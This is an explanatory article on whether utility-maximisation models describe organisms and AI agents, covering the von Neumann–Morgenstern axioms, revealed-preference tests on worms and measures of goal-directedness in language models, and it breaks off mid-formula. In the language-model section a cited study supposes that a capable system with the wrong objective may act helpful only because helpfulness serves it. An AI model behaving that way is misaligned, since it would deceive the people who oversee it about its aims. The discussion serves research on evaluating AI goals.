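# Do utility-maximisation models describe organisms and AI agents?

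## What does it mean to model something as maximising utility?

A utility-maximisation model treats an agent as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and chose the option with the highest expected utility. An agent can be anything that takes one option over another, such as a shopper, a bird choosing between flowers, a worm crawling toward one patch of bacteria, or a language model picking between two answers. Economists built the model to describe people's choices, and biologists and neuroscientists have since applied it to animals. AI researchers use it to measure present systems and to forecast what more capable ones will do.

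People disagree about whether the model is valid for any of these agents, and about whether it fits better or worse as an agent becomes more capable. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "maximises utility". Someone who says that a worm maximises utility may mean only that its choices are consistent with each other. They could also mean that a formula fitted to those choices will predict the next one, or that some cells in the worm carry a signal of value. The mathematics comes first because it is not in dispute.

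### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a way things can turn out for the agent. A preference is the agent's comparison of two options. A ≻ B means the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ~ B means it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means it either strictly prefers A or is indifferent.

If an agent can rank a finite set of options from best to worst without loops, we can give each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. A rule that does this is a utility function in the weakest sense. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, we could give A, B and C the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters.

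Order is not enough once chance comes in. Most real options are lotteries, meaning options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The expression 0.6A + 0.4C stands for a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Someone who ranks A over B over C might take B for certain over that lottery, or might not; it depends on how close B comes to A. So the numbers have to measure distance as well as order. If they do, the expected utility of a lottery L is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

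EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Utility in this sense is different from money. A person with $1,000 in savings may refuse to stake all of it on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble pays $2,000 on average. That person may still be maximising expected utility, provided that u($1,000) is larger than 0.2·u($10,000) + 0.8·u($0). Utility is also different from pleasure and self-interest. Outcomes can include what happens to others, so an animal that gives its food away may fit the model as well as one that hoards it.

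### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries, without assuming that people weigh utilities by probabilities. They asked what conditions those preferences must meet for the expected-utility formula to reproduce them. They identified four, the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms. L, M and N stand for any lotteries, including sure outcomes.

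- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. L ≽ M, or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: the comparisons do not loop. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p for which pL + (1−p)N ~ M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every N and every p above 0.

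How strong the completeness axiom is depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, since the agent must end up with something. If a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, the axiom is much harder to satisfy. For example, many people have no settled view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

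A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would accept one by one but that would leave it worse off by its own preferences.

Continuity can hold even when one of the outcomes is death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill, which most people would do even though a car might hit them on the way. The axiom can sound absurd in such cases because hardly anyone thinks they would accept some chance of dying in return for $10.

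A coin toss illustrates the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers L to M and must choose between them before a coin is tossed. On tails it gets its choice, and on heads it gets N whatever it chose. The heads outcome is the same either way, so it should not affect the choice, and the agent should still pick L. This reasoning is attractive, but real choosers depart from it. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, found that monkeys violate independence, and that the violations would make sense if the animals treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four axioms and found higher compliance when the models reasoned before answering.

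### The theorem, in both directions

An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The axioms follow easily from expected utility. If a single number ranks the lotteries, any two can be compared and the ranking cannot contain loops. As p moves from 0 to 1, the expected utility of pL + (1−p)N moves continuously from EU(N) to EU(L). If M ranks between L and N, it therefore equals EU(M) at some p, which gives continuity. Mixing L and M with the same N multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds (1−p)EU(N) to each. This cannot change their order, which gives independence.

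The other direction is the surprising one, and its proof is more or less a recipe:

1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
2. For any outcome x in between, find the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble with chance q of the best outcome and 1−q of the worst. Continuity guarantees that there is one. Set u(x) = q.
3. Take any lottery, however complicated, and replace each outcome in it with the equivalent gamble from step 2. Independence guarantees that the agent's ranking of the whole does not change.
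4. What remains is one large gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the expected utility of the original lottery. The agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

(The recipe also needs the agent to treat a gamble over gambles as equal to a single gamble with the same overall odds.)

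The choice of 1 and 0 in the first step was arbitrary. If u represents the preferences, so does any function u′ = a·u + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. Such a change is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes are therefore meaningful, but the zero point and the size of the unit are not.

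Utilities therefore can't be compared across agents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people have the same preferences over three holidays, and over lotteries among them, so they get the same utilities. Yet one may love the top holiday while the other finds it only the least bad of the three. Likewise, a utility of 0.6 for a worm and a utility of 0.6 for a person share only their position on two separate scales.

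### A worked example

An airline assigns seats. A passenger prefers a window seat (A) to an aisle seat (B), and an aisle seat to a middle seat (C). Asked about random assignment, she turns out to be indifferent between a guaranteed aisle seat and a lottery with a 60% chance of the window and a 40% chance of the middle. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

She now faces a choice that nobody has seen her make before. One option is an even chance of a window or an aisle seat, and the other is a 70% chance of a window seat and a 30% chance of a middle seat.

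- Half A, half B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8
- 70% A, 30% C: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

If she obeys the axioms, she takes the even chance of window or aisle. We can reach the same answer without using utility. She values the aisle seat the same as a gamble with a 60% chance of the window and a 40% chance of the middle, so a 50% chance of the aisle is equivalent to a 30% chance of the window and a 20% chance of the middle. With the 50% chance of the window she already had, she is choosing between an 80% chance of the window and a 70% chance.

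Other scales give the same forecast. With u′ = 10u + 20, the seats score 30, 26 and 20, and the two lotteries score 28 and 27. But the forecast depends on the measured indifference, not only on the ranking of the seats. If she had been indifferent at a 10% chance of the window, u(B) would be 0.1, the even lottery would score 0.55, and the forecast would flip, even though she would still rank window over aisle over middle.

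The passenger knew the odds, but a foraging animal usually does not, and neither does a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such cases using a longer list of axioms. They apply to preferences between acts whose results depend on facts the agent is unsure of. Preferences that satisfy the axioms determine a utility function and a unique set of probabilities. On the standard interpretation, these probabilities are the agent's beliefs.

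### Three readings of the model

The theorem establishes that some function reproduces the passenger's preferences, but it doesn't establish that she stores, computes or consults that function, so she need not have the number 0.6 in her head. Three machines could make exactly her choices: one multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds the products, one converts every lottery into an equivalent chance of a window seat, and one looks up the answer in a long table. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart.

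This leaves room for three readings of "it maximises utility".

The weakest interpretation is the as-if description, which means only that the agent makes the choices a maximiser of some function u would make. Most economists defend expected utility theory in this form, and the fact that people do not calculate before they choose is no objection to it.

If we use a utility model to predict choices as well as describe them, we also have to assume that whatever produced the past choices will keep working the same way when the options change. A function that fits past choices perfectly can still fail to predict new ones.

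The strongest reading is about inner mechanism: something inside the agent represents the value of the options, and that representation drives the choice.

Philosophers have argued for decades over how to interpret decision theory, and they usually distinguish two views. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls them the mentalistic view, which takes utilities to be psychologically real, and the behaviouristic view, which takes them to be mere representations of preferences. Philosophers tend to favour the first and economists the second. Okasha concludes that the mentalistic view is better for describing agents, but that advice on how to choose requires the behaviouristic one. A review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out one complaint against the behaviouristic view: if utility only measures what an agent chooses, it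 cannot explain why the agent chose it, and it can predict choices only to a limited extent. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, nevertheless sides with the economists, arguing that even people who want explanations in terms of beliefs and desires should interpret preferences behaviourally.

Going from behaviour to mechanism requires an inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms while its actual beliefs and desires were quite different from those derived from its preferences, and that some other formula might match its psychology better. But they still hold that the expected-utility representation is the best explanation available. That may be reasonable for human adults, about whom we know a great deal from other sources, but we have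 much less other evidence about worms and neural networks, so it seems better to examine their internal workings.

Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, recorded brain activity as well as choices. They offered two macaques a choice between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble between a larger amount and a very small one, and varied the odds until the animal was indifferent, as in the airline example. In a separate task without choices, they recorded single neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, while the monkeys saw cues for the probability and size of a coming reward. The neurons responded in a graded way to both, and their responses to two prospects were equal when the animal's choices had shown indifference between them.

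This is about as direct as evidence for the mechanism reading gets. But the experimenters recorded the neurons without disturbing them, so they found a signal of the right shape, and how far choice depends on it remains open. The result also bears only on the continuity axiom. The monkeys that Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested violated the independence axiom, so a value signal in the brain is compatible with behaviour that no expected-utility function fits.

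### Consistency, good reasoning and fitness

A worm cannot report its preferences, so an observer has to infer them from what it chooses when other options are available. Preferences inferred this way are called revealed preferences. A single choice of X over Y shows only that X is at least as good as Y for the agent, since an indifferent agent might have taken X at random. Inconsistency appears only across several choices, as when an agent reliably takes X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Economists use the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) as a formal test of whether choices made under different prices and budgets are consistent.

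Passing such a test shows only that an agent's choices are consistent. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) distinguish three meanings of "rational" in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*. Technical rationality is consistency of choice. Psychological rationality is good reasoning about what to choose. Biological rationality is choosing in ways that serve inclusive fitness, roughly the spread of the agent's genes. None of them requires any of the others. An animal that always takes red berries over brown ones and brown ones over leaves is consistent, even if the red berries are poisonous and it has never reasoned about anything. A person can think carefully about two job offers and still choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

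So consistent choices are not evidence that a creature is clever, nor are inconsistent choices evidence that it is badly adapted.

### Two conditions with nearly the same name

Much of the experimental work on animals and people tests a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding a third option does not change the relative preference between two others. In the stock example, a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, he chooses apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress tells him there is also cherry.

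The vNM independence axiom is a different condition from IIA. IIA concerns adding options to a menu without changing the existing ones. In vNM independence, the menu always has two options, but each is replaced by a lottery between it and the same third option.

An agent can satisfy IIA without satisfying vNM independence, and vice versa. Suppose the airline passenger scores each option by its expected utility and adds a bonus of 0.1 if the outcome is certain. Each option's score is the same whatever else is available, so she satisfies IIA. She prefers a guaranteed aisle seat, which scores 0.7 (0.6 plus the bonus), to a 65% chance of the window seat and otherwise the middle, which scores 0.65. If each option is then mixed half and half with the middle seat, neither is certain, so the bonus no longer applies. The scores become 0.3 and 0.325, and her preference reverses, which violates vNM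 independence. Now suppose another passenger follows expected utility between any two options but always picks the second-best of three. Her pairwise preferences satisfy all four vNM axioms, but she violates IIA.

The vNM theorem is about one fixed ranking of lotteries, so anyone who uses that ranking to predict choices from larger menus is assuming IIA on top of the axioms. Violating IIA is not always a mistake. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. The guest's choices become consistent if the outcomes distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple when another remains. It is hard to decide how much redescription of this kind to allow, because with enough of it no choice counts as a violation.

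### Four tests of validity

The obvious test is whether the model fits the choices already observed, but a good fit is informative only if the agent had enough opportunity to fail. With three options and one choice from each pair, there are eight possible patterns, and only two are cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. An agent that flips a coin for each choice will therefore appear transitive 75% of the time. With five options and ten pairs, it will appear transitive about 12% of the time. A report that an organism obeyed the axioms needs to include the rate at which random choices would have obeyed them. Even a perfect record supports the axioms only by extrapolation, because the theorem covers infinitely many lotteries and an experiment covers a few dozen.

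Predicting new choices is a harder test to pass by luck. The forecast about the two seat lotteries is such a test, as long as nobody used that choice to work out u(B).

A utility model also has to be compared with rival descriptions, both for simplicity and for whether its forecasts differ from theirs. With three outcomes, the model has one free number, u(B), which settles every choice between lotteries over A, B and C. A table of the passenger's past choices would fit them perfectly but would be no simpler than the choices themselves. A more serious competitor is the rule of avoiding the middle seat above all and breaking ties by the chance of a window. This rule ranks window over aisle over middle. It also correctly forecasts that she will take the even chance of window or aisle over the 70/30 gamble, so that choice would not favour the utility model over the rule. Her indifference at 60%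 does count against the rule, because someone following it would never trade a guaranteed aisle seat for any risk of the middle. A choice between a 90% chance of the window and a certain aisle seat would also distinguish the two, since the utility model forecasts that she will gamble and the rule forecasts that she will take the aisle.

The remaining test is whether the model matches the mechanism that produces the agent's choices, which no amount of choice data can settle. It requires recordings like those from the macaques' amygdala or, better, interventions in which researchers change the supposed value signal and see whether the choices change as the model predicts. A model that fails this test can still serve as an as-if description, but the failure matters a good deal to anyone who expects the agent to keep pursuing the same ends in situations where nobody has observed its choices.

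## If every behaviour fits some utility function, what does the model claim?

The as-if reading requires only that an agent's choices maximise some utility function. Unless something limits what the function may depend on, we can write one down for any behaviour, including a robot's aimless twitching.

The construction is short. An agent's policy is a complete rule for what it does in each situation, and its history is the full record of what it has observed and done. Take any policy π and define a utility over histories:

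u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is one that π allows at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π ends up with a history worth 1, whatever happens in the world. No policy can do better than 1, so π maximises expected utility regardless of what the agent believes about the world. This holds for any π, whether clever, stupid or random.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) uses a utility function that assigns 1 to each step where the agent does what its policy dictates. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. All three maximise expected utility for some function, and nobody can exploit them, but it seems odd to say that they want anything. Shah uses these examples to argue against the forecast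 that advanced AI must pursue goals because it will be coherent. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that pressure towards coherence can still make some behaviour more likely.

All of this is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, an observer could hardly ever see an agent break the axioms. No history happens twice, so the observer never sees the agent choose between the same two histories again, and can always rank the history the agent took above the ones it passed up.

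An older version of the argument, familiar from internet forums, "wraps" any agent, whatever its design, in a second program. At each step the second program runs the agent to find out what it would do, gives that action a utility of 1 and every other action 0, and then takes the action with the highest utility. The result is a utility maximiser that behaves exactly like the original and is only slightly longer. But we have to run the original agent to learn an action's utility, so we learn nothing new about the agent's behaviour from the utilities. People who defend wrapping have one good reply, that for some agents a much shorter function would produce the same behaviour.

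### Three choices

Suppose an agent chooses between X and Y, between Y and Z, and between X and Z, and has a strict preference each time. Six of the eight possible patterns fit a ranking of the outcomes, and the other two are cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

| X or Y | Y or Z | X or Z | Ranking that produces the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | X | X ≻ Y ≻ Z |
| X | Z | X | X ≻ Z ≻ Y |
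| Y | Y | X | Y ≻ X ≻ Z |
| Y | Y | Z | Y ≻ Z ≻ X |
| X | Z | Z | Z ≻ X ≻ Y |
| Y | Z | Z | Z ≻ Y ≻ X |
| X | Y | Z | None |
| Y | Z | X | None |

A utility function over outcomes assigns one number to each of X, Y and Z. To produce the first cycle, these numbers would have to satisfy u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), which is impossible.

If utility depends on the situation as well as the item, "X when the alternative was Y" and "X when the alternative was Z" get separate numbers. The function then has six numbers, two for each offer, and the numbers for one offer don't constrain those for another. Giving 1 to whatever the agent picked and 0 to whatever it left reproduces any of the eight choice patterns, including both cycles.

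The two models also differ in what they predict. After seeing the agent take X over Y and Y over Z, someone using the first model can predict that it will take X over Z, while someone using the second can't predict anything. The first model makes a claim about behaviour by ruling out certain patterns of choice. With ten options, it rules out all but about one in ten million.

So the claim "this agent maximises utility" is incomplete until someone specifies what the utility may depend on. Redescribing the last apple in the basket to make the choices of Amartya Sen's polite guest consistent was a small step from the first kind of function towards the second.

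The comments under *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a forum post about goals and evolved habits, include a dispute about the same point. One commenter describes an agent that moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, forever. No utility function over states fits this behaviour. The post's author answers that a function over histories does, which is true because A, AB, ABC and ABCA are four different histories. The commenter replies that a function fitted to those observed histories doesn't determine whether the agent will go to B next. To predict its next move, we have to assume that the agent treats its second visit to A like its first, and if we assume the same for every state, the cycle counts against the model again.

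### Limiting utility to outcomes or resources

The most direct solution is to specify in advance what the agent may care about. The forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* does this for a deterministic world in which only the final state has value.

Suppose a robot can move between three rooms at every step, and only the room it is in at midnight matters. Its policy is to stay where it starts. When it starts in room 1, it could end in room 2 but doesn't, so room 1 must be at least as good as room 2. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of starting and final rooms, so the only utility functions that fit give all three rooms the same value. Such a constant function fits every policy, so it explains nothing. A robot that heads for room 3 from anywhere does fit an informative function. The post proves that a policy fits only constant functions exactly when its inconsistent choices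 link all the final states together.

The result holds only if the utility function ignores everything before midnight. If the function can also reward each step, it can reward the first robot for staying put, and every policy is again optimal for some non-constant function. The post concludes that coherence is a non-trivial property when an agent acts now to influence something later, and that the usual triviality complaint leaves this case out. The theorem involves no uncertainty, though, and the proof fails when the agent is unsure what state it is in, as animals normally are.

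Another natural restriction is to define utility only over resources. If only fruit and money count, someone who pays a penny for each of three swaps and ends up with the fruit she started with has lost three cents. But this restriction can also make sensible behaviour look irrational. Grace gives the example of a person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If only money and location count, she has been money-pumped, but she wanted to see Paris. Shah makes the general point that functions over snapshots of the world can't capture everything we're interested in. For instance, the final state may not show whether someone kept a promise. A modeller who narrows the domain gets a model that can fail, but then has to decide whether a failure is due to the agent or to the choice of domain.

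### The intentional stance

Another approach is to allow any utility function and ask whether using it is helpful. This goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do what makes sense given them. In Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

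*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, applies this idea to the twitching robot. We could predict the robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or with one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that maximises a function rewarding whatever the robot does. The second program is far longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. A chess program is different, because asking which move would help it win is much quicker than working out its next move by following its source code on paper.

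In these examples, a utility-maximisation model can save the observer effort or give a shorter description of the system. How much effort it saves depends on what the observer knows. Shah objected that many people without technical expertise have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about laptops taking over the world. The length of a description depends less on the observer, because changing the programming language it is written in changes the length by at most a fixed constant. For a simple device, however, that constant may be larger than the difference in length we're trying to measure.

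### Is the goal shorter than the behaviour?

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns the second kind of gain into a quantity. The behaviour complexity of an agent is the length of the shortest program that takes its history so far and returns its next action. The utility complexity has two parts. The first is the length of a program that scores histories so that the agent's behaviour is optimal. The second is the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's actual behaviour from all the others that would be equally optimal, and we choose the scoring program that makes the total smallest. Then

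telos = behaviour complexity + C − utility complexity

where C is the fixed cost of wrapping. Since wrapping is always available, the margin is never negative. The second part of the utility complexity deals with the function that gives everything 0. That function is very short, but every behaviour maximises it, so we would still have to spell out nearly the whole of what the agent does.

The post gives a pocket calculator as an example of a low-telos system, because the goal of displaying the right answer takes as long to describe as the procedure for getting it. An AI that maximises paperclips is at the other extreme, because its behaviour is endlessly varied but its goal fits in a few lines. Humans fall in between, since no short goal summarises our collection of evolved habits very well.

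The paperclip case is weaker if we ignore running time, because we can then describe the AI's behaviour with a general-purpose planning program that contains the paperclip goal. This description is longer than the goal alone by the fixed length of the planner, so the margin stops growing however elaborate the behaviour gets. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe this problem for a similar measure and suggest penalising programs for the time they take. But if we count running time for the mechanical description and not for the planning behind the goal description, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting each bit of the goal twice, which shows how much the result depends on what the modeller chooses to count. Nobody can compute the telos margin exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a behaviour.

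### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues also built a version that they could run. They pit two families of explanation against each other. A device maps what it senses to what it does, while an agent does whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. Each family is a weighted mixture of many specific hypotheses. If the observer starts out thinking the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

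P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test used a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device hypotheses, each move depended on the last move and whatever was in the cell ahead, while in the agent hypotheses the triangle headed for one of the balloons. The researchers scored each family by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole path, so a lower score means a better explanation.

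When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent family scored 11.3 and the device family 18.2. Lower scores are better, and this gap makes "agent" more than 900 times as likely. When the triangle followed the walls, the agent family scored 45.6 and the device family 20.1. A rule for turning at walls explains that path better than saying that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon, when it needed only 36, still counted as an agent because the device family explained its path even worse.

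Two other trials show that the result depends on which hypotheses are compared. In one, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then changed course for another. When agents could have only a single goal, the agent family scored 92.1 and the device family 64.5 (lower is better), so the method classified the triangle as a device. When the researchers allowed agents to switch goals, the agent score dropped to 30.3 and the same path was classified as an agent's. In the other trial, the triangle moved at random. Neither family explained the movement well (141.6 for device, 144.1 for agent), but the method still gave "device" a 92% probability, because the probabilities of the two families had to sum to 100%.

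### Better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare predictions based on a goal with predictions based on random choice, rather than with those based on a mechanical rule. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, at whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random.

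In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right with equal probability, and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. For a single decision, this gives

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

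with β = 0 for random movement and larger β for greater skill. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts that the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its movements under this model is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. Under a coin toss it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. So does one that always runs away from it, because the measure ignores whether the system seeks the outcome or shuns it.

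If we don't know the utility function, we can search a whole class of them for the best predictor, but the result can again be trivial. Suppose a mouse always runs left and finds the cheese half the time. No utility function based on cheese predicts its moves better than a coin toss, so its goal-directedness score for cheese is 0. If utility may depend on the direction of movement itself, a preference for left predicts every move and the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, and they conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They avoid the problem by measuring goals over variables that exclude the actions. However, a system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure will score low.

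They also tested MEG on a simulated walker crossing a grid beside a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four on each side of a corner, the score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The walker always headed for the nearest target squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official reward did.

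### A rock, a thermostat and a planner

The table applies each repair to three simple cases. The planner is a system that searches for the best route to a goal.

| Test | Rock | Thermostat | Planner | What the modeller chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility over final outcomes only | Only a constant function, if it stays wherever we put it | Fits a liking for the set temperature | Fits its goal | What counts as an outcome, and what else was reachable |
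| Intentional stance | Physics predicts better | Borderline | Goal predicts better | The observer's knowledge and computing power |
| Telos margin | Low | Low | High, if running time costs something | Programming language and charge for time |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Device | About even | Agent | The candidate rules and goals, and their weights |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | 0, if it has no alternatives | Maximum for its few options | Maximum, if its route is the only best one | Decision and target variables, and the environment |

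Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we say instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes that path. The stone scores 0 on MEG because it has only one option. But if a modeller added an imaginary option of rising, the stone would get the maximum score because it never rises. So deciding whether something makes choices at all is part of the modelling.

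The tests disagree about the thermostat. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple, so a test that compares the two descriptions gives close to a tie. MEG tests only whether the goal predicts behaviour better than chance, without comparing it to a mechanical description, so a thermostat that always switches the right way scores as well as the perfect mouse. A high MEG score is therefore evidence that a system's success at something isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show that a goal describes the system better than a rule would.

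No row in the table depends on how the system works inside. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose policy network can play at a high level without searching ahead. When it plays this way, it only reacts to the board. They still favour the agent description, because "it wants to win at Go" is far simpler than a long list of numerical weights.

### Measures for language models

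*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goal-directedness from ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks a skill or because it has the skill and doesn't use it, and only the second kind of failure counts against its goal-directedness. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed by this standard. The researchers set the task instead of searching for a goal that fits the behaviour, so calling a model goal-directed isn't trivially true. But they can't tell from a low score whether the model was pursuing something else.

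*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse that always runs left supports this, since it scores either 0 or the maximum depending on which variables its utility function may include. But two researchers who agree on the variables, the alternatives and the environment will calculate the same score. Stating the variables also lets researchers debate whether they are the right ones, which is harder when someone says only that the mouse maximises utility.

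Looking inside the system may help with that choice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with a study of internal representations, on the grounds that a capable system with the wrong objective may still behave helpfully because helpfulness is useful to it. MacDermott and colleagues had proposed something similar, using utility functions that take a network's internal states as input.

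*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for predicting AI agents, but says that precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" have yet to be found. In the meantime, it points to the time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. This measures ability, and a system could score well on it whatever its goals were.

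## Do worms and slime moulds choose as if they maximised utility?

An experimenter who offers an animal two foods can assume in advance that its utility depends only on the amounts eaten, and that more of either food is always better. Some patterns of choice then fit no utility function, and economists test for them with the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). They had used it on children and adults before Katzen and colleagues applied it to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a microscopic roundworm with 302 neurons. The worms' choices satisfied GARP. But two other laboratories had already found that the same species violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and one of them had also found that it violates transitivity. A slime mould, which has no neurons, violates IIA too. Whether these results conflict depends on how strict each test was and on what produced the choices.

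### How GARP works

A shopper has $8 to spend on oranges and apples. On Monday oranges cost $2 and apples $1, and she buys three oranges and two apples. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two oranges and three apples. She spends her whole budget both times, and neither basket looks odd by itself. Together they are a problem for utility maximisation, because each basket would have cost only $7 on the other day.

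| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 3 oranges, 2 apples | $8 (bought) | $7 |
| 2 oranges, 3 apples | $7 | $8 (bought) |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket of two oranges and three apples for $7 and spent her last dollar on a fourth apple. She didn't, so Monday's basket is at least as good to her as two oranges and four apples, and therefore strictly better than Tuesday's basket. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for $7 and added a fourth orange, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's basket is strictly better than Monday's. No utility function over amounts of fruit can satisfy both conditions.

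GARP extends this to chains of choices. One basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. If a chain of such comparisons leads from basket A to basket B, GARP requires that she never bought B when A was strictly cheaper. Choices pass GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the amounts would produce them. With only two goods, choices that violate GARP always include a pair that directly contradict each other, so checking pairs is enough.

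The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index that measures how bad a violation is by how far we'd have to shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. The shopper scores 7/8, or 0.875, because each day she passed up a $7 basket when she had $8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

GARP involves no lotteries, so an animal could pass it and still violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) independence axiom. The utility function only has to rank the baskets correctly. But GARP is more demanding in one way than a test of whether choices between single items are transitive. Katzen and colleagues point out that single-item choices involve no amounts, so they can't show whether an animal trades one good against another consistently.

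### Bacteria at seven prices

*C. elegans* eats bacteria, which it sucks in with a muscular throat. The researchers put one worm at a time into a chip with fluid channels and held its midsection with a vacuum clamp, leaving its head free to swing between two streams of bacteria flowing side by side. One stream carried a species on which worms grow fast, and the other carried a species of medium quality. Electrodes detected each contraction, or pump, of the throat, and a camera showed which stream the head was in.

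The worm's pumps play the part of money. The price of a food is the number of pumps needed to swallow one bacterium, which is 1 divided by the density of the bacteria, so diluting a food by half doubles its price. The chip imposes the budget, because a pump spent in one stream is a pump not spent in the other. If a worm makes a fraction f of its pumps in the better food, and the densities are d_H for the high-quality food and d_M for the medium one, then per pump it eats

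q_H = f × d_H and q_M = (1 − f) × d_M

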